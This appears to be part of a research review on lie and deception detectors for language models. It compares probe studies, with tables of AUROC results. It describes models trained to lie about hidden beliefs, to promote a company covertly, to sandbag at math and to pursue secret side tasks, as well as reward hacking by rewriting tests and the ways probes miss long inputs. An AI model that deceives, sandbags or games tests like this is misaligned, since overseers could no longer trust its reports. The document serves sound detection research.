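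How much could wrong labels lower a detector's score? Suppose a random share ε of the labels is wrong in a dataset with equal numbers of lies and truths. A detector with a true AUROC of A then appears to have an AUROC of

ε + (1 − 2ε) · A

Random label errors do not explain the detectors' failure on new types in the fine-tuning study. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.75, which matches the best result on new types. But the same limit would apply to the types in the training data, where the detectors scored 0.95, so at most 5% of those labels can be wrong at random. Predictable label errors can still explain the failure. For example, if every switch to the user's opinion is labeled a lie, a detector can learn that rule almost perfectly and then fail on other lies.

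Reward hacking has less of this problem because a developer can run the real tests. Smith and colleagues think models that modify tests are probably acting on reflex, but a developer who only wants to stop them from doing so doesn't have to decide whether they intended to deceive anyone.

### Models trained to lie about a verified belief

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to get more reliable labels. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They also used a model to check the labels in one earlier dataset, and its labels differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones.

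The researchers then trained 13 models of their own, using seven hidden behaviors and two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One behavior is to assume that every user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, a model with this behavior uses the feminine form, but it denies having information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also tested some of the beliefs on new kinds of tasks, where the newer Qwen models with a gender belief acted on it in 78% of cases.

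They tested three detectors that use activations or token probabilities:

- The Apollo probe learns from statements of fact that follow an honest or a deceptive instruction.
- The Did-You-Lie probe learns from the model's own answers, using the activation at its yes-or-no reply to a question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

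Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
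| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning that it still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. It therefore failed partly because of a badly placed threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers to instructions. A judge model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

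Authorship can't explain the Did-You-Lie probe's drop, because the researchers fitted a separate probe for each trained model on that model's own answers. To find the cause, they put the gender behavior into an ordinary Qwen model's system prompt instead of training it in. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored near chance, so they don't work on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its drop on the trained models to the fine-tuning.

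The system prompt also contained an instruction to lie, as the probe's training data had. The honest answers in this test came after the same system prompt, so the probe can't have relied on the presence of the instruction alone. But it could have detected that the instruction applied to the question, and the fine-tuned models had no such instruction.

### Better results from mostly off-policy data

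*Telling FIBS* reports better results on some of the same trained models, with probes whose training data came mostly from other models. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. In most families, the researchers took an existing conversation and added a question about the model's previous answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The reply can be true or false whatever came before:

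| Previous answer | Reply to the added question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

Neither the previous answer nor the word "yes" alone predicts the label, so a probe has to combine the two. A prompt that led to the deceptive answer also occurs with both labels. In the families where models wrote their own lies, the researchers added off-policy samples so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

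| Study | Who wrote the training samples | Prompts for truths and lies | Basis of the training labels | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | Mostly the tested models | Different in the published examples | Contradiction with a neutral answer, then GPT-5 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Cooney and colleagues, Did-You-Lie probe | The tested model | Instructions to be honest or to lie | The instruction, for facts the model knows | 0.75 |
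| *Telling FIBS*, strongest probe | Mostly other models | Similar for both labels in most families | Mostly facts stated earlier in the transcript | 0.94 |

The last row has the highest score, whereas it should have the lowest if off-policy training data were the main obstacle. This result is consistent with the mixing formula when authorship is balanced across the labels.

The studies also differ in other ways. The strongest probe in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer that uses six layers and every token of the final exchange. Linear probes fitted to single layers on the same data had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Judged against the worst of these linear probes, the better architecture accounts for all of the transformer's improvement over the Did-You-Lie probe. Judged against the best, it accounts for about half. The Gemma models in the Anthropic study may also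 be harder to probe. On prompted lies, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 for the largest Gemma-3 model and 0.93 for a Qwen 3.5 model of the same size.

More varied training data seems to help detectors only a little. In a test on agents with a secret side task, more training samples improved the probes, but adding families without adding samples helped little. With 39,000 samples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This agrees with the finding that combining types of lie didn't improve the fine-tuned detectors.

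The best AUROC in this agent test was 0.987. A system prompt told the agents to pursue the side task, so a probe could partly rely on detecting that instruction. For the largest Qwen model, the test compared 4,807 steps after the agent began the side task with 5,875 steps before it began and 11,021 from agents without a side task. A probe that detected only the instruction would tie on the earlier steps and win against the rest:

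(11,021 + 0.5 · 5,875) / (11,021 + 5,875) ≈ 0.83

Most probes on the largest models did better than that. But side-task steps also come later in a run, which may have helped the probes. Comparing steps at similar points in the run would test this.

The best-controlled experiment uses a model trained to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The model denies to every user that it has such a goal. This denial is a lie to enterprise customers but true for free users, and the two prompts differ by only one line. At a threshold with about 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. The probe's training data came from elsewhere, so it couldn't have learned that the word "enterprise" indicates a lie. However, the true denials to free users ranked above other honest denials 75% of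 the time, so belief may not be the only influence on the probe's scores.

For a model trained to do badly at math in English, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model doing this. The researchers think that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, which would make the original label wrong. But the example also adds evidence against the model's denial to the transcript, and most of the probe's training data contains such evidence. A probe that detects only contradictions with earlier text would also improve.

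### Short inputs and long ones

Some shifts, such as a change in input length, are unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on attack requests hidden among whole code repositories. They made the harmless long inputs in a similar way, so the added code didn't reveal the label.

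| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens, with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe failed because averaging scores over a long input dilutes the signal. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and it appears among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The request alone averages +5, but the whole input averages −0.999. The highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is +5 in both cases.

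Taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a longer input has more chances to contain a high-scoring token by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much. The probe in the third row, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those Gemini had rewritten as stories.

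A reward hacking detector could fail in the same way if the model's responses grow longer during training. The two lines that redefine `run_tests` contribute much less to an average over 10,000 tokens of reasoning than to an average over a short solution.

### Telling the failures apart

Poor transfer can have three causes, and each needs a different fix. The detector may respond to the source or the prompt, it may recognize only a narrow form of the behavior, or the labels may be wrong.

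| Cause | Observation that would point to it | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source or prompt | Equally good samples from two sources, or honest answers to two kinds of prompt, get different scores | Balance the sources and prompts across the labels |
| Narrow form of the behavior | With author and prompt fixed, the detector ranks familiar cases well and new ones badly, and a few correctly labeled new cases fix this | Add more forms, or change how the detector combines tokens |
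| Wrong labels | Reviewers who can't see the scores often side with the detector on its apparent errors, and much less often overturn labels on other samples | Relabel the data or redefine the behavior |

The most useful missing test of the fine-tuned lie detectors would compare honest answers given with and without pressure. If the detectors score the pressured answers higher, they are partly detecting pressure. If they don't, the researchers could add a few verified lies of a new type to the training data and test the detectors on other lies of that type. If a detector still failed, that would suggest that the model doesn't represent that type of lie in a usable way, or that the labels are unreliable after all.
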